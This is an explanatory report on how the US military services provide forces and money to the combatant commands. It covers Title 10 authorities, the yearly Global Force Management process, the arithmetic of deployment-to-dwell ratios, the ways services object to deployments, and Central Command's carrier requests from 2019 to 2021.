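# How the US Military Services Supply Forces and Budgets to the Combatant Commands

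## Who supplies and who uses US military forces

The US military services recruit, train, pay and equip the forces that the combatant commands send on missions. The services are the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, and at times the Coast Guard. The combatant commands are joint headquarters, meaning that they employ units from several services, and each is responsible for a region of the world or a function such as transport. For example, a destroyer in the Persian Gulf is a Navy ship with a Navy crew, but it gets its missions from Central Command.

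The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in July 2026, lists eleven combatant commands. Seven cover regions: Africa, Europe, the Middle East, North America, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Indo-Pacific, and space from 100 kilometres up. The other four handle strategic deterrence, special operations, transport and cyber operations. The five services belong to three military departments, because the Department of the Navy includes the Marine Corps and the Department of the Air Force includes the Space Force. A civilian service secretary heads each department. Each service also has a military chief, who advises the President and the Secretary of Defense as a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff but does not command operations.

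The military services, which supply forces, and the combatant commands, which use them, both answer to one civilian, the Secretary of War. An executive order introduced that title in September 2025, but statutes still say Secretary of Defense. Two processes under the Secretary connect the services and the commands. Global Force Management moves units to the commanders who need them. Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE) is the yearly process in which the Pentagon decides what to fund and commanders try to influence what the services buy. The services' control of people, equipment and money might give them some influence over the commanders. Whether it does depends first on what the law lets each side do.

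### The settlement of 1986

The National Security Act of 1947 created a single defence establishment. President Truman had urged Congress to create one, arguing that the Second World War had shown the need for unified direction of land, sea and air forces. In 1958, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, lawmakers added that each military department operates under the authority, direction and control of the Secretary of Defense. The services still kept strong control over units that joint commanders nominally led. Advocates of reform pointed to the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which used an improvised force from four services.

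The Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act, which became law on 1 October 1986, set the division between supplying and commanding forces that still holds. It added rules to Title 10 on the combatant commanders' powers and their direct line to the Secretary of Defense and the President. It also rewrote the duties of the three service secretaries in nearly identical terms. Each service secretary runs all the affairs of a department, but is subject to the Secretary of Defense and to the chapter on combatant commands, so command takes precedence over supply when the two conflict.

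### What Title 10 requires

Under the current Section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the service secretaries must assign to the combatant commands whichever forces the Secretary of Defense specifies. The Secretary must keep those assignments consistent with the force structure that the President has prescribed for each command. Once a unit is assigned, only the Secretary can transfer it to another command or back to its service, under procedures that the President has approved.

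The 1986 law required the service secretaries to assign "all forces" to the combatant commands, except those that carried out the departments' own functions, such as recruiting and training. In 2016, Congress changed "all forces" to "specified forces" and added that any force not assigned to a command remains with its military department. A combat unit can now legally stay under its service, and a commander who wants such a service-retained force has to ask for it.

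Combatant commands request forces through allocation, which differs from assignment mainly in how long it lasts. According to *Global Posture* (Bradford, 2022), a paper for the US Army War College, the Secretary of Defense either assigns forces to a command in a standing set of tables or allocates them on rotation. Assigned forces usually need more buildings and more support for families. Bradford writes that they show a stronger commitment to the region but may be harder to use elsewhere in the world.

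Section 162 also sets the chain of command, which runs from the President to the Secretary to the combatant commander unless the President directs otherwise. The service secretaries, the service chiefs and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, are not in it. Under section 163, the President may route communications with the commanders through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the commands' activities, but this oversight carries no power of command. The Chairman also acts as spokesman for all eleven commanders on their operational requirements. In this role, the Chairman collects, evaluates and combines the requirements, then makes recommendations to the Secretary on the needs of each command and of all of them together.

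Section 164 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes a combatant commander responsible to the President and the Secretary for carrying out missions, and directly responsible to the Secretary for the command's preparedness. The commander may give assigned forces orders on "all aspects of military operations, joint training, and logistics", set the chain of command, and organise and employ units as the commander thinks necessary. The commander may also coordinate and approve the parts of administration, support and discipline that the mission requires, including control of resources and equipment, internal organisation and training. This last power could let a commander intervene deeply in the services' work, but it covers only what the mission requires, and the Secretary can direct otherwise.

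Commanders have less control over careers. Unless the Secretary of Defense waives the requirement, a service needs the commander's agreement to put an officer on the commander's staff or in charge of a command directly under the commander. A commander may suspend an officer but can only recommend reassignment. The commander evaluates the performance of each directly subordinate commander and sends the evaluation to the service secretary and the Chairman. The service largely decides the officer's next post, so a colonel or one-star general on a two-year tour has reasons to keep both the commander and the service content. As a partial remedy, Section 164 lets a commander require subordinate commanders to disclose all their communications with the rest of the department, including those on subjects outside the commander's authority.

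Congress also requires the Secretary to ensure that each commander has enough authority over assigned forces to command them effectively, and a commander who thinks otherwise must promptly tell the Secretary. The U.S. Code's *Commanders of combatant commands* now includes a rule, added by Congress in December 2025, that if the President removes a combatant commander or moves one early, Congress must receive notice and a statement of the reason within five days. The President still makes the decision, but the rule makes it harder to make such changes quietly.

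Under section 165, the service secretary who assigned a force to a command remains responsible for its administration and support, subject to the commander's powers under section 164. The Secretary of Defense may, after consulting the service secretaries, give all or part of that responsibility to another body, such as a defence agency or a combatant command. A service that supported a commander's units badly could therefore lose the work, but only if the Secretary chose to reassign it.

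Sections 7013, 8013 and 9013 set out the services' duties, covering the Army, the Navy with the Marine Corps, and the Air Force with the Space Force respectively. Each section lists the same twelve functions, including recruiting, organising, supplying, equipping, training, mobilising and maintaining, and makes the service secretary responsible for performing them so as to meet the current and future operational requirements of the combatant commands. The 1986 wording required this only "to the maximum extent practicable". Congress deleted that qualification for the Army in 2003, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, and did the same for the Navy and the Air Force.

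Two things weaken this duty to supply, which is unconditional on paper. First, the service secretary owes it to the Secretary of Defense, so a commander who thinks a service has fallen short cannot enforce it and can only report the matter upward. Second, the words "current and future" cover two demands that compete for the same units. A brigade that deploys this year spends less time preparing for a larger war later in the decade, so a service can cite the clause to justify either sending the brigade or keeping it at home. Service secretaries may also make recommendations to Congress about the Department of Defense after informing the Secretary.

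### One battalion with two superiors

Military staffs use three terms for these powers. Combatant command authority is the full set in section 164. A commander holds it over assigned forces and cannot delegate it. Operational control is the part that concerns missions: organising a unit alongside others, giving it tasks, and directing its operations and joint training. A commander can delegate it to a subordinate, and the Secretary can transfer it for the length of a deployment. Administrative control covers a unit's other affairs, including pay, personnel, equipment, maintenance, unit training and most discipline. It follows from section 165 and the services' own duties.

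In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the Secretary has not assigned an Army Patriot battalion based in Texas to any command, so the Army retains it. The battalion is an air-defence unit of several hundred soldiers with radars and missile launchers. The Secretary then allocates it to Central Command for nine months. From the date in the order, Central Command has operational control. Its commander, acting through lower headquarters, decides which airfield the battalion defends, how its radars work with friendly aircraft and ships, and under what rules its crews may fire. The Army retains administrative control. It pays the soldiers, replaces the injured, ships spare parts, picks the next battalion commander, and plans how the unit will rest and retrain once it is home.

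The battalion's commander therefore has two superiors with different priorities for the same nine months. Central Command wants the launchers on alert every day, but the Army will have to pay for the worn radars and persuade tired soldiers to re-enlist. US Army Central, the Army headquarters within Central Command, settles many of these conflicts because its general answers to Central Command for missions and to the Army for upkeep. If that headquarters cannot settle a conflict, the next official with authority over both sides is the Secretary of Defense.

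The Army and Central Command have separate authority over the battalion. The Army cannot tell the crews to hold their fire or move to another airfield. Central Command cannot keep the battalion past the end date without a new decision from the Secretary, and it cannot order more interceptors from the manufacturer with Army funds.

If the Secretary had instead assigned the battalion to Central Command, the commander would hold combatant command authority over it and could, for example, approve changes to its training or internal organisation where the mission required them. The Army would still pay for it. If the battalion were already assigned to Indo-Pacific Command, that command would keep combatant command authority during the loan but lose operational control, and with it the use of the battalion, until the unit returned.

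One organisation can both supply and use forces. Bradford names Special Operations Command as a force provider alongside the five services, although it also runs operations. When President Trump directed the creation of Space Command in December 2018, a year before the Space Force existed, he made it both the joint force provider for space operations forces and the command that would use them.

### Where the money sits

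The services' position looks strongest in the budget. Congress appropriated $852 billion to the Department of Defense for fiscal 2023. About 80% of that, or roughly $680 billion, went to the services, as did 95% of the procurement money, according to *Supplemental GMU Research to Support the PPBE Commission* (McGinn, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a study for the commission Congress set up to review Pentagon budgeting. Research money was a little more dispersed, with a quarter going to defence agencies that have research missions, such as the Missile Defense Agency.

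The combatant commands have budgets. Under section 166, the Secretary must send Congress a separate budget proposal for each command's activities, which can include joint exercises, force training, contingencies and selected operations. With few exceptions, this money does not pay for ships, aircraft or battalions. McGinn and colleagues explain that Congress appropriates it to a service that acts as the command's support agent, not to the command itself, except for Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and Transportation Command.

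Newer budget shares on the same basis are harder to find than newer totals. The fiscal 2026 defence appropriations act provides $838.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary*, excluding military construction, which Congress funds in a separate bill. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested about $1.5 trillion. The defence publisher Janes reports requests of $252.3 billion for the Department of the Army, $377.5 billion for the Navy and $391.1 billion for the Air Force, which together make up about $1.02 trillion, or roughly two thirds of the total.

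That fraction is rough and may not mean that the services have lost ground. Much of the 2027 request depends on a separate budget reconciliation bill, and published figures do not all count that money the same way. Janes, for example, gives the department-wide total in discretionary money only. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* puts the Air Force department nearer $397 billion and reports that the largest increase goes to defence-wide accounts, outside the services. Congress may also change the request before it appropriates any money. The 2023 split remains the better guide to who controls the money, though the services' share may fall if Congress grants the 2027 request as it stands.

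### How to tell whether a supplier restrains a user

Congress's stated aims in 1947 were better administration and unified strategic direction, and the 1986 act strengthened the combatant commanders. If the services do restrain the commanders, that is an unintended result of the division of labour between them, and researchers have to look for it case by case.

Restraint also differs from shortage. If every Patriot battalion is already abroad, a commander who wants another goes without, but no one is restraining that commander now. Any restraint would have come years earlier, when the Army proposed how many battalions to have and the Secretary and Congress agreed. A provider restrains a user when the provider's own decision changes what the user can do. Four questions help establish whether this is happening: Can the provider refuse? Can it delay the force, reduce it or attach conditions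 to it? Who settles a dispute? Can the user go around the provider?

Title 10 is fairly clear that a service cannot refuse to supply forces. Each service secretary assigns forces as the Secretary of Defense directs, and no clause lets a service decline. A service can object, but the Secretary of Defense decides whether to accept the objection.

Delays, reductions and conditions are harder to rule out, because a service can impose them without a legal right to refuse. The services decide how a unit trains, how fully it is manned and when its equipment is overhauled, and those choices largely determine when it is ready to deploy. The Army could report the Patriot battalion ready in June when Central Command wanted it in March, or offer two batteries instead of the whole battalion. Such actions could be sound management of a tired unit or a way to keep it without openly refusing, and outsiders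 may be unable to tell which.

The dispute over that battalion would go to the Secretary, who is in the chain of command and also supervises the services. This dual role limits the services' ability to restrain how forces are used. They may well win an argument against one commander, for instance by showing that another command needs the unit more or that the unit needs time at home. Their position is much weaker when the Secretary or the President orders the mission, because the official who wants to use the force then also rules on their objection.

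Combatant commanders can go around a provider through the Chairman, who advocates for them under section 163, or by appealing directly to the Secretary under section 164. They also testify before Congress. Sometimes the simplest option is to use a different supplier. A Navy destroyer can defend a stretch of coast against some of the missiles that a Patriot battalion would engage, so the commander may lose little if the Army successfully objects to sending the battalion. Commanders have no such alternative for heavy bombers, which only the Air Force supplies.

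## How the yearly plan for distributing forces is made

Most units go abroad under a worldwide plan that the Pentagon makes once a year. The system behind it dates from 2005, when the military needed a steady supply of replacement units for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to a U.S. Marine Corps order, the system lets the Secretary match forces to the commanders' known needs before units have to start preparing. A battalion that learns of its mission a year ahead can train for it, and its service can schedule equipment overhauls around the deployment.

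The Secretary sets the rules in the Global Force Management Implementation Guidance, a classified document that a U.S. Space Force instruction describes as the basis for five processes: directed readiness, assignment, allocation, apportionment and assessment. The Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publishes the allocation procedures in a manual, CJCSM 3130.06E. The current edition, published on 12 May 2026, replaced one from June 2024 and calls apportionment "availability for planning". The procedures are public, but the numbers of units are secret.

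### The five processes

William Donnelly, a Marine colonel who ran the force management branch of a combatant command, explains the processes in an article for the Army War College. He cautions that they overlap and that a decision in one often changes the others.

Under **directed readiness**, the Secretary uses the Directed Readiness Tables to tell each service which forces to keep ready, how many, at what level of readiness and for how long. The Secretary bases these requirements on the National Defense Strategy, which ranks the threats the military must prepare for, and on the crises those threats might cause. A hypothetical entry might require the Army, for the next six months, to keep two Patriot battalions ready to leave within ten days.

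Such an entry would require the Army to man, equip and train both battalions to that level. It would also make it harder for Central Command to borrow them for routine air defence, because sending them would leave the Army short of its target. The Secretary could still send them, but would have to accept greater risk elsewhere.

**Assignment** gives commands forces on a lasting basis. The Secretary weighs each command's standing missions against the forces the services have, then lists which units belong to which command in the "Forces For" tables of a memorandum called "Forces For Unified Commands". Donnelly notes that the services retain some forces for training, readiness or functions of their own. These service-retained forces are an important source of units for later loans.

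The commands differ widely in how many forces they are assigned. Indo-Pacific Command has large assigned forces, including the Navy's Pacific Fleet. Central Command has few assigned combat units and relies mostly on allocation, so its commander has to argue each year for much of the force the command uses.

**Allocation** moves forces for a limited time. It produces the Global Force Management Allocation Plan, a set of orders covering one fiscal year. For each force, the Secretary specifies the receiving command, the dates and the authority that command's commander will have over the force. The Joint Staff's operations directorate (J-3) manages allocation, and its force structure and resources directorate (J-8) manages the other four processes.

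Work on the plan starts with the Top-Down Allocation Guidance, a first distribution of forces among the commands. Each combatant commander then refines it in an annual submission, explaining what the command needs and the risk of not getting it. Because the guidance comes first, the commanders respond to a distribution that already reflects global priorities. If the Pentagon began with their separate requests, it would have to cut a total that no one had compared with the forces available.

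Critics have worried about this kind of piecemeal decision. The War on the Rocks commentary *The U.S. Military’s Force-Management Tug-of-War* argues that defence leaders cannot provide forces for everything and lack the direction to prioritise consistently, so they hedge by spreading forces thinly around the world. Guidance from the top should help by making leaders choose before the bargaining starts, but it cannot keep them to that choice, because the Secretary may approve more forces for a command at any time. War on the Rocks has also published an argument for a more disciplined framework for these decisions, as long as it does not restrict the Secretary or the commanders.

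The Joint Staff convenes the Global Force Management Board, a panel of generals and admirals with representatives of the services and the combatant commands. Members compare the commanders' needs with what the force providers can offer and consider the risks of each choice. A service can argue that a proposed deployment would leave too few units ready for a larger war, and a commander can argue that not sending the units would be more dangerous. The Board advises the Secretary, who decides what goes into the allocation plan.

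**Availability for planning** is the set of capabilities that war planners may assume they will have. Each quarter, Donnelly writes, the services report how well they are meeting the readiness requirements and what capabilities planners can reasonably expect. The Chairman passes this on in tables that list capabilities, not named units. A planner might learn, for example, that four Patriot battalions would be available for a war, but not which ones.

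The tables do not move any units, but they limit how ambitious a plan can be. If a commander's plan needs six battalions and the tables list four, the commander has to redesign it or explain the risk of fighting with fewer. The tables also depend on reports from the services, which know the condition of their own units best. A service that judged its units cautiously could make the supply of forces look smaller, though the Secretary and the Chairman can question its figures.

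During **assessment**, the Chairman examines whether the distribution worked, whether some forces were overused and whether enough units were ready. The Chairman then recommends changes, which can affect the next set of readiness requirements, assignments or allocations only if the Secretary acts on them.

### A fiscal year in the system

Each allocation plan covers one US government fiscal year, so the plan for fiscal 2028 runs from 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2028. Before the year starts, the Pentagon has to issue the top-down guidance, collect the commanders' submissions, find units and submit a plan to the Secretary. During the year, the services report quarterly on readiness, and the Secretary adjusts the plan as new needs arise, using a package of draft orders called the Secretary's Orders Book. The Chairman's assessment then informs later plans.

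Units' schedules cover a longer period than the yearly plan. If a brigade leaves on a nine-month tour on 1 October 2027 and its service wants it to spend three months at home for every month away, it must have returned from its last tour by 1 July 2025, 27 months before the fiscal year begins. A commander asking for another brigade in 2027 is therefore asking for one whose rest, repairs and training the service has already scheduled.

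Donnelly reports that, according to a Joint Staff expert, careful assignment and allocation at the start can reduce the number of changes during the year. If a change sends a brigade out three months early, the brigade may miss its main training exercise, and the unit it replaces may come home when the repair depot is already full. The Secretary may still judge the move worthwhile, but the service has to rebuild the schedule for both units.

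Officers also need to know how to use the system. Donnelly describes a memorandum by General Mark Milley, then Chairman, which said that a study team in 2021 had found a lack of understanding of Global Force Management throughout the joint force. Milley made it a special subject in officers' education for the academic years 2024 and 2025. Donnelly had only basic knowledge of the system before he took over the branch. He argues that officers help the Pentagon make better decisions when they can define a requirement and its risk in the system's terms. A commander who submits a weak request may receive fewer forces than the need justifies.

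### How many units it takes to keep one abroad

The services own far more units than they can keep abroad. The difference comes mainly from dwell, the time a unit spends at home between deployments. A dwell of 1:3 means three months at home for each month away.

If each tour lasts *T* months and the ratio of time away to time at home is 1:*r*, a unit spends *T* months away and *rT* months at home in each cycle of (1 + *r*)*T* months. It is therefore away for 1/(1 + *r*) of the time, so keeping one unit continuously in place takes 1 + *r* units. A service with *N* similar units can sustain *N*/(1 + *r*) of these one-unit presences.

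With 24 units and nine-month tours, the sum works out as follows:

| Dwell | Units needed for one presence | Presences that 24 units sustain | Months at home between tours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1:1 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 1:2 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 1:3 | 4 | 6 | 27 |
| 1:5 | 6 | 4 | 45 |

Moving from 1:3 to 1:2 raises the number of presences by a third, from six to eight, without adding units. It also shortens each unit's time at home from 27 months to 18. While a unit is home, its people take leave and change posts, mechanics repair its equipment, and the unit trains, first in small groups and then as a whole. If repairs and leave take a fixed eight months, a unit at 1:3 has 19 months for everything else, and a unit at 1:2 has ten. That is a drop of nearly half, although total time at home falls by only a third.

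The shorter dwell gives a combatant commander two more presences now. The harm to the services comes later, when units have had less training for a large war or when tired soldiers leave. War on the Rocks notes that the services have reason to favour long-term readiness and modernisation, and describes some tension between them and the commanders as healthy. How much dwell is enough depends on how likely the larger war is, how quickly skills fade and how much the extra presence achieves, and officials can reasonably disagree about all of these.

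Longer tours do not solve the problem, because time at home grows in proportion. At a dwell of 1:3, a twelve-month tour needs the same four units per presence as a nine-month tour. Longer tours do mean fewer handovers. If an arriving unit overlaps with the departing one for two weeks, a nine-month tour of 39 weeks adds only 37 weeks of new coverage, so one presence takes about 4.2 units instead of four.

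The calculation also depends on all 24 units being available to deploy. If four are out of the rotation while the Army gives them new equipment, the remaining 20 can sustain only five presences at 1:3. If the Secretary still wants six, dwell falls to about 1:2.3, or 21 months at home. With eight presences, it falls to 1:1.5, or 13.5 months.

### What maintenance and transit add

These deductions can be large for ships. Under the Optimized Fleet Response Plan, which the Navy introduced in 2014, a ship goes through maintenance, training, deployment and a period of continued readiness over about 36 months. A destroyer based at Norfolk, Virginia, that deploys once per cycle for seven months is at home for the other 29, a deployment-to-dwell ratio of about 1:4.1. The Navy therefore needs about 5.1 such destroyers to keep one deployed at all times.

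A deployed ship spends part of its deployment in transit. Sailing the roughly 8,000 nautical miles from Norfolk to the Persian Gulf through the Suez Canal takes about 22 days at 15 knots. The round trip takes about 45 days of a deployment of about 213, leaving at most 168 days in the Gulf. Keeping one destroyer there continuously requires about 6.5 destroyers.

Suppose next that shipyards finish each overhaul four months late and the rest of the cycle slips with it. The cycle grows to 40 months, and keeping one destroyer in the Gulf takes about 7.2 destroyers. Without the delays, a group of 24 could keep 4.7 ships deployed on average, with 3.7 of them in the Gulf after accounting for transit. The delays reduce the number in the Gulf to 3.3. The four-month delay is an assumption, but it is modest compared with the record of larger vessels. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency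 of Congress, reported in 2020 that the Navy's four public shipyards had finished 38 of 51 overhauls of aircraft carriers and submarines late over five fiscal years. The delays totaled 7,424 days, or about 195 days per late overhaul.

The Navy can reduce these losses by basing ships nearer to where they operate. It has based destroyers at Rota, Spain, since 2014, so they do not have to cross the Atlantic before each patrol in the Mediterranean. It can also deploy a ship twice in one cycle, using the months after the first deployment when the crew is still trained. The second deployment quickly gives a commander more presence, but it adds wear and may delay the next overhaul. A combatant commander can ask for either measure and will benefit from it, but the Navy has to provide the crews, the dockyard time and much of the money.

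### How a service's own cycle sets the supply

Each service largely decides how its units move between repair, training and deployment. A Space Force policy directive sets out that service's model and its leaders' duties in Global Force Management. The Army's cycle differs from the Navy's because the Army has different equipment and mostly moves whole units of soldiers, not ships with their crews.

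The Regionally Aligned Readiness and Modernization Model, which the Army adopted in 2021, put units through a 24-month cycle with eight months to receive new equipment, eight to train and eight for missions. If the Army spread 24 battalions evenly across the cycle, eight would be available for missions at any time.

Now suppose the Army added another eight months to the cycle so that the battalions could receive a complicated new radar. The cycle would last 32 months, and only six battalions would be available at any time. The Army would have cut the supply by a quarter without refusing any request. The commanders would compete for six battalions in their annual submissions, and the Joint Staff's planners might see the two missing ones only as a shortage.

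This is the clearest chance the yearly process gives a service to restrain a commander, because the service decides before the commander has anything to object to. A combatant commander could warn the Board that the longer cycle would leave a gap, or take the matter to the Secretary, but would have to argue about radar deliveries and training schedules, which the Army knows far more about.

The Secretary can still prevent it by requiring eight ready battalions in the Directed Readiness Tables. The Army would then have to shorten the cycle again, delay the radar or explain why it could not comply. The tables are a weaker check on quality, because crews can meet a readiness standard with little time to practise on new equipment. The Secretary learns about much of this through the services' own reports.

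A longer cycle also would not prove that the Army wanted to hold forces back. New radars might make each battalion more useful to the same commander two years later, and rushing the change could leave crews unable to operate them. To judge the longer cycle, the Secretary's staff would need the reasons for it and a comparison with the drawbacks of a shorter one before the commanders' submissions arrived.

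## What a service can do when it does not want to send a force

A combatant commander who needs more than the yearly plan provides sends the Joint Staff a request for forces. The Joint Staff validates the request against the Secretary's criteria, then asks a force provider, usually a service, to find a unit. Services tend to dislike these extra requests more than the planned ones because they disrupt training and repair schedules. House members wrote in a letter, reported by ExecutiveGov, that regular circumvention of the yearly plan "is leaving the services scrambling" when the force needs to recover. They wanted commanders to request forces only for truly critical tasks and to accept some short-term risk.

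A service cannot turn a request down. It can choose which unit to offer, describe the harm that sending it would do, object to the draft order, and appeal after the Secretary has signed it.

### Choosing the unit

A service answers a validated request with a nomination, which identifies a unit, the date it could be ready and the risk of sending it. Choosing the unit gives the service some influence, because it knows its own units better than the commander or the Joint Staff does.

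Suppose Central Command wants a Patriot battalion by 1 March and the Army has three at home. Battalion A came back four months ago, so nominating it would start an argument about rest. Battalion B is receiving new radars and could not leave before June, so nominating it would start an argument about the date. Battalion C is ready, but the Secretary has told the Army to hold it for a crisis in the Pacific. If the Army nominates Battalion C, Indo-Pacific Command also has a reason to oppose the move, and the Secretary has to choose between two commanders instead of settling a dispute between the Army and one commander.

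The Army could also offer two batteries instead of a battalion, or substitute another kind of unit. During the Iraq war it retrained artillery soldiers as military police because it did not have enough police units. Pentagon planners call this an "in-lieu-of" solution. A commander may accept a substitute to avoid a longer wait, but some substitutes are poor. For example, an infantry company can guard an airfield's fence but cannot shoot down a missile.

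The Joint Staff can question a service's nomination or ask another service for a similar capability, and the Secretary can order a particular unit to go. Services also have little to gain from offering a bad unit, because their own people would face the danger and the commander would complain to the same officials who will judge the service's next objection.

### Describing the risk

Military staffs distinguish risk to mission from risk to force. Risk to mission is the danger that a commander will fail at a task, for instance because a base has too few launchers to defend it. Risk to force is the danger that a service will not have enough trained people and working equipment, now or in a few years. The commander describes the risk to mission in the request, and the service describes the risk to force in its nomination.

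The commander's risk and the service's risk are hard to compare. Central Command may have intelligence about a possible attack next month, while the Army is worried about how many soldiers will re-enlist next year. The commander's risk is closer and easier to picture, and a Secretary of Defense who declines to send a battalion may have to answer for an attack within weeks. The effects of a missed training exercise are spread over several years and may not appear until a different Secretary is in office. This probably puts services at a disadvantage even when their estimate of the risk is right.

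A service can strengthen its case by giving the specific consequences of sending a force. For example, it could explain that sending battalion A would cancel the battalion's main exercise and leave only one battalion available for a Pacific crisis from April to September. The Secretary can weigh those consequences, and the Joint Staff can check them. The phrase "high risk to force" gives the Secretary little to weigh, especially if the service uses it for every request.

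Services also bring capacity slides to the Global Force Management Board, which summarize how many units of one type a service has, where they are and how many more it could send. A hypothetical Army slide lists ten Patriot battalions: four abroad, two receiving new equipment, one on alert for a crisis and three at home. The three at home have been back for four, 14 and 20 months, and tours last nine months.

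How many battalions the Army could send depends on the dwell rule it applies. At a dwell of 1:3, none of the three is available, because none has had 27 months at home. At 1:2, the battalion with 20 months at home qualifies. With no minimum, all three could go. A commander who accepts the Army's count of ten can still dispute the rule, and may do better to ask the Secretary for an exception than to argue over where the battalions are.

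### Limits on deployment and mobilisation

The Pentagon sets a minimum dwell for all forces, so a service does not have to make a new argument in each case. Since November 2021, the goal for active-duty forces has been a dwell of 1:3 and the minimum has been 1:2. For reservists, the policy compares time on active duty with time off it, and sets a goal of 1:5 and a minimum of 1:4. Sending people back sooner than the minimum allows requires the Secretary's approval.

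The battalion that has been home for 14 months after a nine-month tour has a dwell of about 1:1.6. The Army and Central Command cannot agree on their own to send it. The minimum requires the Secretary to decide, which makes the exception visible, but a Secretary who thinks the mission is worth it can still send the battalion.

A dwell rule also does little for a unit that is already abroad, because it covers only the rest between deployments. When a commander asks to keep a ship for another two months, the commander already has operational control of it, and a replacement might need weeks to arrive. The service has to argue for taking away a ship the commander is using, which is harder than arguing against a new deployment.

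Services have more control over some reserve forces. Section 12304b of Title 10 lets a service secretary order reserve units to active duty, without the members' consent, for planned missions that support a combatant command. The orders can last up to 365 days, and no more than 60,000 reservists can serve under the section at once. The service must have included the mission and its costs in that year's budget documents.

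A service therefore cannot use section 12304b to meet a request it did not budget for. If the Army did not plan to mobilise a reserve air-defence battalion this year, Central Command cannot get one under that section, however urgent the need. The President can still call up as many as 200,000 reservists under section 12304, and has wider powers in a declared national emergency. The service's budget choices thus rule out the routine way to mobilise reservists and leave options that need a decision at a much higher level.

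### Taking an objection upward

Before a draft order reaches the Secretary's Orders Book, the Joint Staff asks the services and commands whether they agree with it. A service that disagrees can record a non-concurrence, a written objection with reasons. The objection does not stop the order, but it makes it harder for the Joint Staff to present the draft as having everyone's support.

Action officers, mostly majors and lieutenant colonels or their civilian equivalents, try to settle the matter first, and many disagreements are small enough for them to resolve. For example, the Army might object to sending its battalion on 1 March, and Central Command might explain that the battalion it would replace does not leave until 25 March. If both accept a start date of 20 March, the Army withdraws its objection.

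If they cannot agree, more senior officers try, and the case may go to the Global Force Management Board. Its members might find that Central Command does need a battalion, but that European Command could give one up more easily than the Army could send one from home. They could then recommend that the Secretary move the battalion from European Command to Central Command.

A dispute that the Board does not resolve can go to the operations deputies, the three-star officers who handle joint business for the service chiefs, and then to the Joint Chiefs themselves. The chiefs meet in a secure Pentagon conference room called the Tank, and officers use the same word for the meeting. An urgent request may skip some of these steps, for example when the President wants a ship to move before a board could meet.

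Six of the eight Joint Chiefs lead organisations that supply forces: the chiefs of the five services and the chief of the National Guard Bureau. The other two are the Chairman and Vice Chairman. The combatant commanders are not members, though the Chairman can invite them to meetings in the Tank. The Joint Chiefs only advise, so the suppliers' majority does not give them a veto.

Under Section 151 of Title 10, any member of the Joint Chiefs other than the Chairman may submit a dissenting or additional opinion, which the Chairman must present along with the Chairman's own advice. Before 1986, the Joint Chiefs advised the President and the Secretary of Defense as a group, and critics complained that they watered down their advice until every service could accept it. The Goldwater-Nichols Act made the Chairman the principal military adviser, so the Chairman could give advice the other chiefs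 opposed. Congress allowed separate opinions so that the President and the Secretary would still hear the other chiefs' views.

The Chief of Staff of the Army can make sure the Secretary sees the Army's objection to sending a battalion, even if the Chairman disagrees with it. The chief cannot use the objection to stall, because the Chairman must have procedures that keep individual opinions from unduly delaying the Chairman's advice. The Secretary does not have to act on the objection or reply to it. The chiefs can also advise the President or the Secretary when asked, and can make recommendations to Congress after informing the Secretary.

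Combatant commanders do not have this right of dissent, but they need it less because they report directly to the Secretary. The right mainly makes up for the service chiefs being outside the chain of command. It is hard to know how often the chiefs use it because their advice on deployments is usually confidential.

### After the Secretary signs

A service that still disagrees can submit a reclama, a formal request that an authority reconsider its decision. The appeal is most likely to work if the service offers information the Secretary did not have, rather than repeating the argument it made before the decision. For example, mechanics might have found faults in the battalion's launchers after the Army nominated it. The Secretary could then choose another unit, change the date or confirm the order.

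A service can also ask for reconsideration when circumstances change during the deployment. If the threat that led to the order has eased, the Army could ask to bring the battalion home a month early. The commander would probably answer that the threat eased because the battalion was there, which is hard to test without withdrawing the battalion.

The service has to prepare the unit while the Secretary considers an appeal, because Title 10 does not suspend an order when a service objects to it. But some units cannot go even when ordered. If a ship cannot sail until it is repaired, for example, the service may be the only organisation that knows how long the repairs will take.

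### Central Command's requests for carriers, 2019 to 2021

Aircraft carriers are a good example for studying these methods because the Navy had only 11 and their movements were public. Central Command repeatedly asked for them to deter Iran and support other operations in the Middle East. On 5 May 2019, the White House announced that the carrier Abraham Lincoln and a group of bombers were going to the region. Five days later, the Pentagon added a Patriot battery and an amphibious ship, which it described as part of the command's original request for forces. The Lincoln's deployment was already due to take it to the Middle East, so the order mainly got it there sooner.

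The carrier Harry S. Truman was due to replace the Lincoln, but in August 2019 the Truman developed an electrical fault that kept it at Norfolk. The Lincoln's deployment lasted 294 days, which Breaking Defense (2026) identifies as the longest by a US carrier since the Vietnam War era until this year. The Navy had a genuine reason not to send the Truman, but Central Command still had a carrier because the Lincoln's crew stayed at sea longer.

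General Kenneth McKenzie, who took over Central Command in March 2019, told Congress a year later that carriers had a strong deterrent effect on Iran. He had two at the time, the Truman and the Dwight D. Eisenhower, and the Nimitz followed later in 2020. On 31 December 2020, Acting Secretary of Defense Christopher Miller ordered the Nimitz home after almost ten months. According to press reports, McKenzie had wanted it to stay. In the clearest public reversal of the period, Miller told the ship on 3 January 2021 to remain, citing Iranian threats against President Trump and other officials. It left the region about a month later.

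Those who wanted to rest a carrier came closest to succeeding in this episode with Miller's first order, which lasted three days. Miller had the power to keep the ship there all along.

The requests continued under the next Secretary, Lloyd Austin. In spring 2021 he kept the Eisenhower in the region to protect the withdrawal from Afghanistan. He then replaced it with the Japan-based Ronald Reagan, the only US carrier with a home port abroad. This left the western Pacific without its usual carrier for much of the summer, even though the Pentagon regarded China as its most important long-term challenge. Austin sent the ship even though both the Navy and Indo-Pacific Command had reason to object.

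Central Command usually got the carriers it wanted, but the Navy's objections may still have had an effect. McKenzie, for example, might have had two carriers for longer without them. The Pentagon normally classifies requests, nominations and non-concurrences, so the public can see where the ships went but not what each side asked for. The record does show that the Navy could not prevent a Secretary from extending a deployment or moving a ship from another region.

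### The Gerald R. Ford in 2026

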